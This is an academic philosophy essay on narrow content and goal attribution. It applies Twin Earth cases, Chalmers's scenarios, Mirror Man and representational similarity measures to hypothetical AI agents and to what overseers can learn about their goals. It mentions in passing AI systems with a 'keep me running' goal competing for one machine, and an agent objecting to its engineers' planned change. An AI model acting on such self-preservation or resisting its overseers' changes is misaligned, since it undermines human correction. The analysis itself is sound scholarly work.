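In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund examined a general thesis of the kind Wedgwood needs, that two terms with the same normative role have the same reference. A term's normative role is its part in deliberation, motivation, emotion and action. Eklund stayed neutral on whether the thesis is true, but argued that moral realists need it if they believe that reality itself favours certain ways of acting. Without it, another community could have a word "right" that guides action just as ours does but stands for a different property. These realists would want to ask which community has picked out what reality favours. They couldn't do so by asking which actions are really right, because "right" is our word and applies to whatever we use it for. If role fixes reference, the problem doesn't arise because there could be no such community.

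McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that the thesis does nothing to secure this kind of realism. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know all the facts about what is right and all the facts about what is "right" in the local sense, and would still face the practical question of which to consult. Similarly, the hospital's records system could know everything about what counts as "consent" in our society and in the duplicate's, but that knowledge wouldn't determine which standard it would follow if someone put it in charge of enrolment.

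In *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) argue that the thesis is false. They invent a predicate, "N", whose single rule is that speakers may apply it to an action only if they have a certain pattern of motives, choices and feelings towards that action. Anne applies it only to acts of selfless charity, Beth to acts of wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying the whims of the moment, and Doug to eating pizza. Each lives in an isolated community that roughly agrees with them. All four follow the rule, so according to the thesis they all refer to the same property.

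If that property is maximising happiness, it might help us predict what Anne will do, but it would be useless for predicting what the other three will do. Nothing in Beth's or Doug's use of "N" justifies holding them to that standard either. Schroeter and Schroeter add that speakers use "N" in logical arguments, collect information about which things are N, and try to remove inconsistencies. This makes it plausible that "N" stands for something, but gives no reason to choose one property over another.

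Robert Williams defended the thesis in 2018 by arguing that we should interpret people in a way that makes their practices reasonable. On his view, if someone uses the word "wrong" to guide blame, it refers to whatever it is in fact reasonable to blame people for, regardless of which actions they call wrong. Schroeter and Schroeter object that this works only if we ignore how the speaker decides what the word applies to.

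We clearly can't ignore a goal's role in choice and planning in general. In one example, a glutton's whole life revolves around pizza. The predicate "is pizza" drives his deliberation, feelings and choices, but it still means pizza, and if he lost his appetite he would go on applying it to the same things. By contrast, someone on Moral Twin Earth might start calling different actions right if her motives changed.

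The consent agent could be like either of them. Further training might remove its reluctance to enrol people who haven't signed. If it still classifies those people as not having consented, its concept is like the glutton's concept of pizza, which drives choices but doesn't get its content from doing so. If it starts to classify them as having consented, the concept's role in motivating the agent was helping to determine what the concept applied to.

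### Two goals with the same practical role

Suppose two agents recruit patients for a trial, and both rate every plan on an inner scale. Each chooses the plan with the highest score, gathers information when it is unsure of a score, and changes its plan when the score drops. The first agent's scores depend on the proportion of enrolled patients who signed willingly, and the second's on how quickly the trial fills. The score has the same motivational role in both agents, but the first agent's goal is about signatures and the second's is about speed.

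Wedgwood's theory is about moral concepts and was not meant to identify the objects of goals in general. If we applied it here, treating a higher score as the thought that one plan is better than another, the scores would stand for the same relation in both agents. We would have to say that both want to do what is better and that the second is mistaken about what that is. Beth, who applies "N" only to cruelty, would also want what is better. An overseer could truthfully claim that either agent shares our goal of doing what is better, but the hospital would learn nothing from this about whom the agent will enrol.

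The score's motivational role shows that it functions as a goal, but not which goal it is. To distinguish the two agents, we have to include what raises and lowers the score. Those inputs are also part of the narrow role, so we can distinguish the goals with conceptual role semantics, though not with a theory of motivational role. But the problem of holism then returns, because the agents learn new things every day that affect their scores. One way to limit this problem is to treat the goal as having two parts: the scale, which a system needs to have any goal, and a concept such as SIGNED WILLINGLY, whose content depends on how the system classifies patients.

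Adding inputs doesn't help with the consent agent and its duplicate, which share every narrow role although, on Burge's account, they have different goals.

We could also describe this pair on the model of Moral Twin Earth. "Consent" may be partly a moral concept, which applies to whatever kind of agreement makes it permissible to enrol someone. If so, the two societies might be disagreeing about what consent requires, as people on the two planets seem to disagree about what is right. The duplicate would then have the same goal as the consent agent, and it too would fail when it enrolled the patient who misunderstood the risks, even though everyone around it approved. We can't describe the reservoir agents this way, because people who call H2O "water" and people who call XYZ "water" aren't disagreeing.

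## When would a narrowly described goal be achieved? (1990–2021)

Neither a role nor a function from contexts to contents is itself a satisfaction condition, so neither specifies when the reservoir agent's goal would be achieved. Fodor knew his theory had this gap. In a passage from *Psychosemantics* that Stich quotes, he said the theory was in a certain sense a "no content" account of narrow content.

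Stalnaker and Frank Jackson think that to represent something is to divide possibilities into those that match the representation and those that don't. A goal divides possible outcomes into those that would achieve it and those that wouldn't. If narrow content makes no such division, it leaves out what the agent values. Philosophers have suggested three ways narrow content could make this division.

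### The environment that suits an agent

Daniel Dennett made the earliest suggestion in "Beyond Belief" (1982). A thinker's notional world is the environment, or class of environments, to which the thinker as currently constituted is best fitted. Whatever is true throughout those environments is part of the thinker's narrow content. Duplicates fit the same environments, so they have the same notional world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two attractions: we don't need to know any broad contents first, and we don't have to ask the thinker anything, so the method works for cats and dogs. The method should also work for a valve controller.

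The reservoir agent is well fitted to places where a liquid runs downhill into a basin, the gauge rises with the level, and opening the inlet lets more liquid in. Places with H2O and places with XYZ both meet these conditions, so the agent's notional world contains a watery liquid of no particular kind.

In the best-known objection, you believe that a homicidal maniac wants to kill you. You would still do better in a world without one, so Dennett's test puts no maniac in your notional world. The reservoir agent can have the same problem. Suppose it expects a drought every August and stores water in the spring. It would keep the reservoir fuller in a country with steady rain, so its notional world has steady rain, the opposite of what it expects. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) generalizes the objection to pessimists, who are often better fitted to worlds in which their beliefs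 are false.

According to the course handout *What's in the head* (2025), Stalnaker thought that the best-fitted worlds look more like worlds where a creature's desires are satisfied than worlds where its beliefs are true. This seems useful for identifying goals, but it requires a standard of fit. Survival might work for an animal, but the reservoir agent has no stake in surviving. If "best fitted" means that the agent achieves its goal there, we have to know the goal already. For example, a wet country suits an agent that wants the reservoir full but not one that wants it empty.

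Stalnaker thought it better to read Dennett as picking out the worlds a creature is best prepared to cope with. If someone believes there is a maniac about, these worlds include one, since the belief leads that person to lock the door. But they also include things the creature doesn't represent. A porcupine's quills prepare it for predators even if it is oblivious to them, and a surge protector prepares the reservoir agent for lightning, though nothing in the agent represents lightning. A notional world also belongs to the agent as a whole, so if the agent has the further goal of sparing its pumps, Dennett's method doesn't tell us which features of that world belong to which goal.

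### The diagonal

Another repair starts from Fodor's function and discards most of it. Consider the reservoir agent's goal state in three contexts. In A, the agent trained on H2O and the reservoir is full of H2O. In B, it trained on XYZ and the reservoir is full of XYZ. In C, it trained on H2O but the reservoir is full of XYZ. If training determines what the goal is about, we can work out whether the goal it has in each context would be achieved in each of the three worlds:

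| Context of the goal state | In the world of A | In the world of B | In the world of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained on H2O, reservoir holds H2O | **yes** | no | no |
| B: trained on XYZ, reservoir holds XYZ | no | **yes** | yes |
| C: trained on H2O, reservoir holds XYZ | yes | no | **no** |

Each row gives an ordinary broad goal, which is about H2O in rows A and C and about XYZ in row B. The bold cells pair each context with its own world. Together they form what Stalnaker called a diagonal proposition, which is how he interpreted Loar's realization conditions. Here the proposition is that the reservoir is full of the liquid the agent trained on. This is a real satisfaction condition, and duplicate agents share it.

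To extend the table, we have to find other contexts in which the same goal state occurs, so we need to know what makes it the same state. Ned Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that every obvious answer fails. Having the same inner symbol isn't enough to make it the same state, for the reason Stalnaker had given against Loar: in another language of thought, Oscar's symbol for "water is wet" might mean that dogs have fur. If we hold the broad content fixed, we exclude Twin Oscar's context, so he and Oscar no longer share the same state. If we hold the narrow content fixed, we get the right results, but we needed the diagonal to find the narrow content in the first place.

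With a frozen AI model, we could require the same program and weights. But then only duplicates could share a narrow content, which was Stich's worry about Fodor's functions. We also couldn't use the diagonal to ask whether next month's version of the reservoir agent has the same goal.

Chalmers adds that the diagonal has no value in worlds that don't contain the state. The thought that someone is thinking should be false in a world without thinkers, but on the diagonal it is neither true nor false there. The same problem arises for a goal in a world where the engineers never installed a controller and rain filled the reservoir anyway. Anyone who treats the agent's goal as a ranking of possible outcomes, as de Blanc does with a utility function, needs to rank this outcome, but the diagonal assigns it no value.

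### Supposing that a scenario is actual

Chalmers's own proposal defines narrow content using scenarios. A scenario is a complete way the world might be that reasoning alone can't rule out, with a marked "centre" that specifies who the thinker is and what time it is for them. For example, Oscar can't rule out by reasoning alone that the lakes contain XYZ, so in some scenarios they do. A thought's narrow content, which Chalmers calls its epistemic content, is the way it divides scenarios into those where it is true and those where it isn't. To classify a scenario, we suppose that we are actually in it and ask whether the thought is then true.

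For example, Oscar and Twin Oscar both think "There is water in my pool." Both should accept this thought if they suppose that they live on Earth with H2O in the pool, or that they live on Twin Earth with XYZ in the pool. Both should reject it if they suppose that they live on Twin Earth and that H2O is found only in the pool. Their answers match although they live on different planets, and a duplicate of Oscar's brain in a vat should give the same answers.

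Oscar has to ask what is the case if the lakes *do* contain XYZ. If he instead asks what would have been the case if they *had* contained XYZ, according to Putnam he should answer that they would have contained no water.

The two reservoir agents therefore share a goal that is achieved when the reservoir is full of the watery liquid found around the centre of the scenario. We take the agent's actual goal and ask whether the scenario achieves it, so we don't have to find the same goal state in that scenario. Block and Stalnaker's question about what to hold constant therefore doesn't arise, at least in its original form. A scenario can count as achieving the goal even if a night watchman is at its centre and nobody ever built a controller.

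Chalmers also answers the holist. Learning usually changes which scenario a thinker takes to be actual, without changing what the thinker should conclude when supposing that a given scenario is actual. When the consent agent learns that its hospital uses tablets, it discards the scenarios with paper forms, but it can still divide scenarios into those where patients consented and those where they didn't, so its goal would keep its narrow content. Chalmers allows that epistemic contents may drift over time, so an overseer would still have to check for this, for instance by giving the agent descriptions of the same imaginary patients before and after an update.

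The descriptions can't contain the word "water", though, because the two reservoir agents would then understand them differently. Chalmers permits only "semantically neutral" terms, which are roughly those that Twin Earth cases don't affect, plus words like "I" and "now" to locate the centre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer on whether any language could meet this requirement and still describe a whole scenario. Block's example of a planet of granular solids gives reason to doubt that even "liquid" is neutral.

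Chalmers replies that the language is an idealisation. A phrase such as "the dominant clear, drinkable liquid around here" is only a rough guide to the content, which is the division of scenarios itself. This may be enough to show that narrow content exists, but it is less help to an overseer, who has to write down what the agent wants in an actual language. If the overseer uses neutral terms and describes the goal as getting certain numbers from the gauge, a jammed gauge could satisfy it. The phrase "whatever moves the gauge" is nearly neutral, but it can also describe a technician's thumb.

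Deference raises a different problem. If the consent agent uses the word "consent" deferentially, its concept picks out whatever people around the centre of a scenario call "consent". Chalmers thinks that a thought containing such a concept may be neither true nor false in a scenario where nobody uses the word. If a hospital in such a scenario installed the agent, it might be neither true nor false that the agent had achieved its goal.

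Finally, Chalmers defines epistemic content by what a thinker ought to conclude, idealising away from ordinary limits. He suggests imagining that the thinker has the help of a supercomputer. But a controller trained on gauge readings doesn't draw conclusions about hypothetical planets, so it is unclear what we would be idealising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same question about animals. Chalmers's method may therefore not apply to the reservoir agent, although the contents it gives are more plausible than those from Dennett's method. Dennett's applies easily to the agent but gives it the wrong contents.

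### Offering the agent a swap

Agents use their goals to compare outcomes, which creates a difficulty that doesn't arise for beliefs. Suppose two more capable controllers, both trained on H2O, can follow a plain message. Their engineers write that they will replace all the liquid in the rivers, pipes and reservoir with a different liquid tonight. Every gauge will read as before, and the town will notice nothing. One controller, the role agent, wants the reservoir full of whatever plays the watery role, so it is indifferent to the change, while the other, the stuff agent, objects because it wants the liquid it was trained on.

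The diagonal can express this difference. Accepting the offer leads to a reservoir full of XYZ and an agent that trained on H2O, as in context C. On the diagonal, the stuff agent's goal is not achieved in C, as in the table, but the role agent's goal is. Both goals are achieved in A and B. So the two agents have different narrow contents, as they should, because agents that respond differently to the same message can't be duplicates.

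A familiarity agent wants the reservoir to hold whatever liquid it originally trained on, but it doesn't mind which liquid that was. If XYZ had filled the rivers all along, including during training, that would have been just as good for the familiarity agent, but not for the stuff agent, because on Putnam's account the stuff agent's goal is about H2O and that world has none. The stuff agent's result is the "no" in row A under the world of B, which isn't on the diagonal. The two agents have the same diagonal in every context, so diagonal content can't distinguish them.

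Chalmers has a parallel example about belief. If we use "Julius" as a name for whoever actually invented the zip, then "Julius" and "the inventor of the zip" have the same epistemic content. We notice a difference only when we consider how things might have been, because Julius might not have invented the zip.

In a note, Chalmers concludes that the epistemic content of a desire has to be two-dimensional. It is a table showing what would satisfy the desire in each alternative world, given each scenario that might be actual. His example is "I wish I were two inches taller", which means taller than I actually am. If we used only the table's diagonal, where the world being evaluated is also the one taken as actual, I would have to be two inches taller than myself, so the wish could never come true. The whole table is still narrow, because duplicates share all of it.

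The loss doesn't affect what the stuff agent and the familiarity agent will do. No plan could change what they originally trained on, so their rankings of plans will be identical. The diagonal is enough for a developer to predict their choices, but not to know what they value.

Even a match across the whole table is a weak basis for claiming that two agents share a goal. If the stuff agent on Earth had a duplicate trained on Twin Earth and the two had to run one dam together, the first would try to fill it with H2O and the second with XYZ, provided they could find out which was which, although their goals have the same narrow content. Chalmers notes that two people who think "I am hungry" also have the same epistemic content, and each then looks for food for himself. Similarly, two AI systems with the goal "keep me running" have the same narrow goal but may compete for a single machine.

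### Mirror Man

*Narrow Content* (2018), by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, attacks all of these repairs at once. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, summarise its thesis as the claim that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless". The argument depends on some exact definitions:

- A thought is a particular representational state that occurs in an agent at a time.
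- A content assignment is a function that gives each thought a content.
- An assignment is narrow if a thought's content depends only on the thought's qualitative properties and its qualitative relations to other things going on in the agent. ("Qualitative" means that what matters is what the thought is like, not which particular thought it is.)
- An assignment is truth-conditional if a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which the thought occurs, settles whether it is true.

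Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne grant that narrow assignments exist, since giving every thought the same content would produce one. They argue that none is likely to be useful, and that a useful one would at least have to be truth-conditional. For goals, we can substitute "achieved" for "true", so a useful assignment would at least have to specify the conditions under which a goal is achieved.

A narrow content has a truth value only relative to certain circumstances, or parameters, and a possible world alone isn't enough. Suppose Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices in the same world, each thinking "I am in room 250", and only Varnsen is right. Their thoughts have the same narrow content, so we have to add a parameter for the agent. Similar cases require one for the time. A world, an agent and a time make up a centred world, which both the diagonal and Chalmers's scenarios use.

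Mirror Man is a counterexample to that combination. The two halves of his brain are mirror images. He has two thoughts at once, one in each half, and he would express both as "Kit is human". In one thought the name refers to a person on his left, and in the other to a wax replica on his right. The thoughts are qualitatively alike, so a narrow assignment has to give them the same content. Yet one is true and the other is false, even though they occur in the same world, in the same agent and at the same time.

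There are further counterexamples even if we add other parameters, such as location. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conclude that only drastic additions would work, such as a parameter for the thought itself. The same content could then be true relative to one thought and false relative to another, which they regard as an extreme form of relativism.

Mirror Man is biologically far-fetched, but engineers could build something close to him. Suppose an AI system runs two copies of a vision program, each with its own camera. The first camera faces a full reservoir, and the second faces a scale model with a painted surface. The engineers reduce each picture to a coarse black-and-white grid, so that both copies receive the same numbers. Both copies then form the state "The reservoir is full", which is true of what the first camera faces and false of what the second faces. If each copy also has the goal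 of keeping its reservoir full, the first copy's goal is achieved and the second's isn't, though both copies are running in the same system at the same time.

### Replies to Mirror Man

Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a "formidable stumbling-block" for internalists. But he suggests, as Chalmers does in a 2018 review, that mirrored halves aren't qualitatively identical, just as a left glove isn't exactly like a right one. The engineers can avoid this problem by mounting the two chips so that half a turn of the board exchanges them, since rotation doesn't turn a left-handed object into a right-handed one.

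In 2019, Anandi Hattiangadi suggested that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are in effect two agents. His case would then be like Varnsen's, and the parameter for the agent would be enough. Her suggestion is quite plausible for the two vision programs if nothing connects them. It is less plausible if both report to one planner, which opens a shared sluice only when both reservoirs are full, because the two states then belong to the same piece of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other cases that neither reply covers.

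*Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways of interpreting the case and argues that none refutes internalism. *Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* (2022) argues that internalists can deny that such pairs of thoughts differ in truth value. This denial is hard to accept in the camera case, because anyone standing beside the model can see that it isn't a full reservoir.

Alex Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, argues that the framework is not well suited to the dispute. He defends assigning contents to an agent as a whole instead of to individual thoughts, though he expects this to make matters worse for internalists. In their reply, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that some of their objections to such assignments weren't decisive, and that on one way of constructing them Mirror Man would pose no problem. Assigning contents this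 way has a serious drawback for anyone studying AI systems from the inside, because a researcher who found a goal state in one of the two programs couldn't give that state a content of its own.

Chalmers proposed a different fallback, that content might depend on what is inside the agent, including *which* thought is in question and not just what the thought is like. He thinks this view, which Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call quasi-internalism, would still be "internalist enough to be interesting". It handles the two cameras easily, since the states in the two programs are different states. But it allows duplicates to differ in content, so we couldn't conclude that the two reservoir agents share a goal just because they are duplicates.

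Chalmers also thought that the relativism Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reject might have promise. We can apparently think "The thinker of this very thought is human", and whether that is true depends on which thought we are evaluating. In 2002, he had suggested that the centre of a scenario might need to mark a particular experience or thought as well as a person and a time. Jeff Speaks argued in 2021 that this kind of relativism collapses into quasi-internalism if it is to give the right results about what we can know by reasoning alone. If Speaks is right, such relativism cannot preserve the principle that duplicates share every content.

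For the camera system, the relativist can say that both programs have the same goal, that the reservoir in front of *this* camera is full. To find out whether the goal has been achieved, an overseer has to know which program is in question, and can follow the cable to the camera.

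## Measuring whether two systems share a concept (1998–2026)

Duplicates share every narrow content, but overseers usually have to compare systems that aren't duplicates, such as the consent agent before and after an update. In 1983, Putnam argued that nobody could say when two thinkers have the same narrow content. Block had no criterion for sameness either, but suspected that a theory based on degrees of similarity wouldn't need one.

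Block hoped that degrees of similarity would resolve puzzles about meaning in the way that degrees of confidence resolve a puzzle about belief. Suppose a writer believes each of the 300 claims in her book but also believes that the book probably contains a mistake. If belief is all or nothing, she seems inconsistent. The puzzle disappears if she is 99 per cent confident of each claim, since the chance that all 300 are true is then only about 5 per cent (if the claims are independent). Degrees of similarity would likewise let us say that the consent agent's concept is quite like a doctor's without deciding which inferences are constitutive.

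### Similar in what respect?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity can't replace sameness when we explain actions. Such explanations rely on a principle like this:

If an agent wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q does, and believes it can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, it will try to bring about Q.

An agent's desire and its belief have to be about the same thing. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to diamonds as they can, but someone who wants a diamond has no reason to visit a shop that she believes sells only imitations. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without a tiger, and we think partly in order to tell such landscapes apart. Fodor and Lepore explain that similarity, unlike identity, is similarity in some respect, and what an agent does can depend on which respect it is.

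But this principle concerns the desire and belief of a single agent, which can use the same inner state in both. The consent agent uses CONSENT both in its goal and in its belief that a certain patient hasn't consented. Its reasoning can be exact even if that state is only roughly like a doctor's concept. The objection is more serious for an overseer who predicts that the agent will do what a doctor would do, because even one difference between the two concepts may matter for the next patient.

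We also can't use similarity to tell when a goal has been achieved. Fodor and Lepore point out that being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make "Nixon is dead" true. A reservoir that is nine tenths full is very similar to a full one, but the goal of filling it hasn't been achieved.

Their other objection is that nobody knows how to measure similarity of content. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are positions in a space. To represent faces, for example, a brain might use one dimension for the width of the nose and others for further features, perhaps twenty in all, so that similar faces lie close together. (Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) recommends this work to people thinking about language models, because Churchland was among the first philosophers to study their predecessors in detail.)

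We can compare two positions only if they are in the same space. Suppose you know that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, and Churchland's proposal doesn't specify how similar our concepts of Nebraska are in that case. Even if our spaces have the same number of dimensions, we have to know that your dimensions mean the same as mine, which is the problem that similarity was supposed to avoid.

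*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) quotes another version of this argument from Fodor (1998). Suppose we say that our concepts of George Washington are similar because we share many beliefs about him. This explanation relies on sameness of content again if our beliefs are the same, and it explains similarity by similarity if they are only similar.

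### Comparing distances instead of positions

Churchland replied in 1998 that what matters is a state's position relative to the system's other states, together with its causal links to the environment. Position relative to the axes doesn't matter, so two systems don't need the same axes. He relied on a method from Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, which compares two neural networks as follows:

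1. Present the same inputs to both networks, and record the activity that each input produces in the hidden units, which lie between input and output.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every two recorded states.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The measure doesn't require comparing a state of one network directly with a state of the other, so the networks can have different numbers of units. The score also stays the same if we shift, rotate, reflect or rescale either space.

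As a small example, we can compare the consent agent with the hospital's records system, which uses CONSENT only to label files. The table lists both systems' distance matrices for four concepts pair by pair, using invented numbers.

| Pair of concepts | Consent agent | Records system |
|---|---|---|
| CONSENT and SIGNATURE | 1 | 3 |
| CONSENT and WITHDRAWAL | 4 | 9 |
| CONSENT and HARM | 9 | 17 |
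| SIGNATURE and WITHDRAWAL | 3 | 7 |
| SIGNATURE and HARM | 8 | 16 |
| WITHDRAWAL and HARM | 5 | 10 |

The average distance is 5 for the agent and about 10.3 for the records system. To get the correlation, we subtract the average from each distance, multiply the results pair by pair and add them up, which gives 81. We then divide by a number that reflects how much each list varies:

r = 81 / √(46 × 143.3) ≈ 0.998

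So the two systems arrange these concepts almost identically, although the distances in the records system are about twice as large.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four codes, which are like the sense organs of four species. One code gave twelve measurements of the light as decimals, another gave the same measurements in binary, and a third turned each measurement into a bump of activity over five units. The fourth numbered the samples from 001 to 627 without describing the light.

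Five networks learned from each code. Correlations between networks with the same code were above 0.87, and those between networks with different codes for the light were above 0.8. The networks that learned from sample numbers were somewhat less similar to the rest. In another experiment, the networks had from three to ten hidden units, and those with the same code still had an average correlation of about 0.93.

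These scores are less surprising than they look. The three codes for the light were already similar before training, with correlations of about 0.6 or more. The sample numbers were almost unrelated to the other codes, but they carried some information about colour because the samples were in order of colour. In the later experiment, the correlation between networks that learned from light and those that learned from numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Training also pushed the networks towards similar arrangements, because they all had to produce the same five labels. The experiment still answers the challenge about dimensions, because it compares systems whose dimensions differ in number and meaning.

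Fodor and Lepore objected that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a network's activity space are its units, while the dimensions of a semantic space are features such as the width of a nose. A method that finds similar patterns of activity therefore needs a further argument to show that the patterns have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore imagined two people who place ROCK at the same point on the dimensions of hardness, colour and weight. One of them also has a dimension for being alive, and thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock don't seem similar, although they agree on every dimension they share.

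This example is a problem for methods that look only at shared dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell's method isn't limited to those. If someone thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles, ROCK should have an unusual position relative to TURTLE and other animals, and a test that included those concepts would detect it. The demand for a further argument is still fair. We know which sample produced each state in the colour networks and which label it led to, but without that information, matching distances could belong to any subject with the same structure.

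A low score can also be misleading. Two networks might sort the colour samples into exactly the same groups but still get a low correlation because they place the groups differently, with red next to purple in one network and next to green in the other.

### Matching concepts without labels

Laakso and Cottrell knew which states to pair because the same sample had produced both. If we don't know this for the records system, and have only four unlabelled states and the distances between them, we can try all 24 ways of pairing its states with the agent's and choose the one with the highest correlation. The correct pairing has a correlation of 0.998. The next best, which swaps CONSENT and SIGNATURE, has 0.961, and all the others are below 0.6. Concepts that are close together are easy to confuse in this way because they have similar distances to everything else. This is a problem for an overseer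 who wants to know whether the agent wants consent or just signatures.

With some arrangements, the search has no unique answer. Suppose that two systems both place KINDNESS, HELP, HURT and CRUELTY along a line at 0, 2, 7 and 9. We could pair each concept with its namesake, or we could pair KINDNESS with CRUELTY and HELP with HURT:

| Pair in one system | Distance | Its partner after the exchange | Distance |
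|---|---|---|---|
| KINDNESS and HELP | 2 | CRUELTY and HURT | 2 |
| KINDNESS and HURT | 7 | CRUELTY and HELP | 7 |
| KINDNESS and CRUELTY | 9 | CRUELTY and KINDNESS | 9 |
| HELP and HURT | 5 | HURT and HELP | 5 |
| HELP and CRUELTY | 7 | HURT and KINDNESS | 7 |
| HURT and CRUELTY | 2 | HELP and KINDNESS | 2 |

Both pairings have a correlation of exactly 1, so we can't tell from the distances which state is HELP and which is HURT. Adding PAIN, which is very close to HURT, would let us tell them apart if nothing were equally close to HELP. Adding PLEASURE as well might make them indistinguishable again.

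Goldstone and Rogosky studied how well such matching works when two systems differ slightly. Their program, ABSURDIST, has a unit for every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other. Each unit starts at about 0.5. It rises if its two concepts have similar distances to other concepts that the program is also beginning to pair, and falls if either concept is more strongly paired with another. After several thousand rounds, the program accepts the pairings whose units are above 0.55.

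This procedure can succeed even when two concepts look interchangeable. In one test, two of the five concepts in a system had the same four distances to the others, in a different order. The program still identified both every time because it also used the distances among the other concepts. Distances fail to distinguish two concepts only when the whole arrangement has a symmetry like the one between HELP and HURT.

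In the main tests, one system consisted of random points on a plane, and the other was a copy in which each point had moved slightly. With random movements of 0.3 per cent, the program matched every concept correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three concepts, 74 per cent of those with five and 92 per cent of those with fifteen. More concepts give the program more chances to make a mistake, but they also make each concept's set of distances more distinctive.

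Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that people can have corresponding concepts without having identical ones. John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows they grow from spores, but his concept of a mushroom still corresponds to hers. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because his concept of a crocodile matches hers better. This account avoids Fodor's dilemma about George Washington because the program starts with distances inside each system and doesn't need to assume that the systems share any belief.

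But the copies in these tests were nearly perfect. When the movements increased to 0.6 per cent, the program matched all fifteen concepts in only 17 per cent of trials. That is still far better than guessing, but two AI systems with different training may well differ by much more.

Outside information helped the program a great deal. With fifteen concepts and movements of 0.6 per cent, it found 31 per cent of the correct pairings on its own. Giving it one correct pairing would have raised that figure to at most 35.6 per cent if it had helped with that pairing alone. The figure rose much further, because each correct pairing makes others easier to find. The program did best when it combined distances with information about individual concepts, such as the size and brightness of the things they stand for.

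"Outside" here means outside the network of concepts, so it includes perception. A defender of narrow content can therefore use some of this information. If one state becomes active whenever a camera shows an injury, that state is probably HURT. The camera's signals are part of the short-armed role that duplicates share. A defender can't use the difference between H2O and XYZ. The two reservoir agents would get a perfect score on any test of this kind.

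### Language models and people

Language models allow researchers to try this with thousands of concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that different AI models are converging on a common way of representing the world. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated representations of texts from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs to learn from. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites both as evidence that models arrange concepts in similar ways. Other studies in the survey found similar arrangements across languages, and between language models and image models.

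The way a language model's states for different words are arranged can resemble the way the things those words name are related, or the way another model's states are arranged, even if its state for "dog" resembles neither a dog nor the other model's state for "dog". Søgaard points out that researchers have used such resemblances to extract bilingual dictionaries without giving their programs any translations, and argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words in the same language.

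A working dictionary is better evidence of a match than a high correlation, since it has to pair individual words correctly. But even a good one may mismatch neighbouring words, as our example with CONSENT and SIGNATURE suggests. Opposites such as "help" and "hurt" are also likely to be mismatched, because people use them in many of the same sentences. Søgaard concludes that language models have at least "weak" reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself. This cautious conclusion is about what words refer to and doesn't cover a model's goals.

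The same method can compare an AI system with a person, although we can't record the person's hidden units. Psychologists have long asked people to rate how similar two words are and used the ratings as distances. A hospital could ask a doctor to rate every pair of words in a list that included "consent", "signature", "pressure" and "understanding", then correlate the ratings with the distances between the same words inside the consent agent. The result would depend heavily on the list, and a test without "understanding" could miss the main difference between the agent and the doctor.

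### A high score and a misinformed patient

Neuroscientists use nearly the same method, which they call "representational similarity analysis", to compare brains with one another and with neural networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms, and argue that this may be why studies comparing primate vision with neural networks contradict each other.

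The consent agent shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent and a doctor's diagnostic program each have one relevant unit, which is 1 for patients the system counts as consenting and 0 for the rest. The agent's unit tracks whether patients signed willingly, and the program's unit tracks whether they both signed willingly and understood the risks. We test the two systems on 100 patient files, in which 50 patients signed willingly and understood the risks and 50 did neither. The systems agree about every file, so the distances between states in one match those in the other, and the correlation is 1.

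Suppose we add one patient who signed willingly but thinks the trial drug is a proven cure. The agent groups this patient with those who consented, and the program groups the patient with those who didn't. The correlation falls only to 0.96, because the new patient appears in just 100 of the 5,050 pairs. If we had tested the systems on this patient and only four ordinary ones, two of each kind, it would have fallen to 0.17. Only the proportion of ordinary patients differs between the two tests, so the score depends on which patients we chose. This is Fodor and Lepore's point about respects in a practical form. It also means that a score of 0.96 doesn't measure how often the agent will treat patients as the doctor would.

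A single correlation can also hide differences in overall shape. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) criticises the usual method because it compares distances pair by pair. For example, one system might arrange the hours of the day in a closed circle, while another leaves a small gap between midnight and one o'clock. Nearly all the distances would be the same, but only the first system would represent each day as running smoothly into the next.

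### The same map of harm, opposite goals

Suppose two agents choose between three plans for running a ward, and both represent the harm each plan would do as 0, 1 or 5. One agent chooses the plan with the least harm, and the other chooses the plan with the most.

| Plans compared | Distance in either agent | First agent chooses | Second agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 0 and harm 1 | 1 | harm 0 | harm 1 |
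| Harm 0 and harm 5 | 5 | harm 0 | harm 5 |
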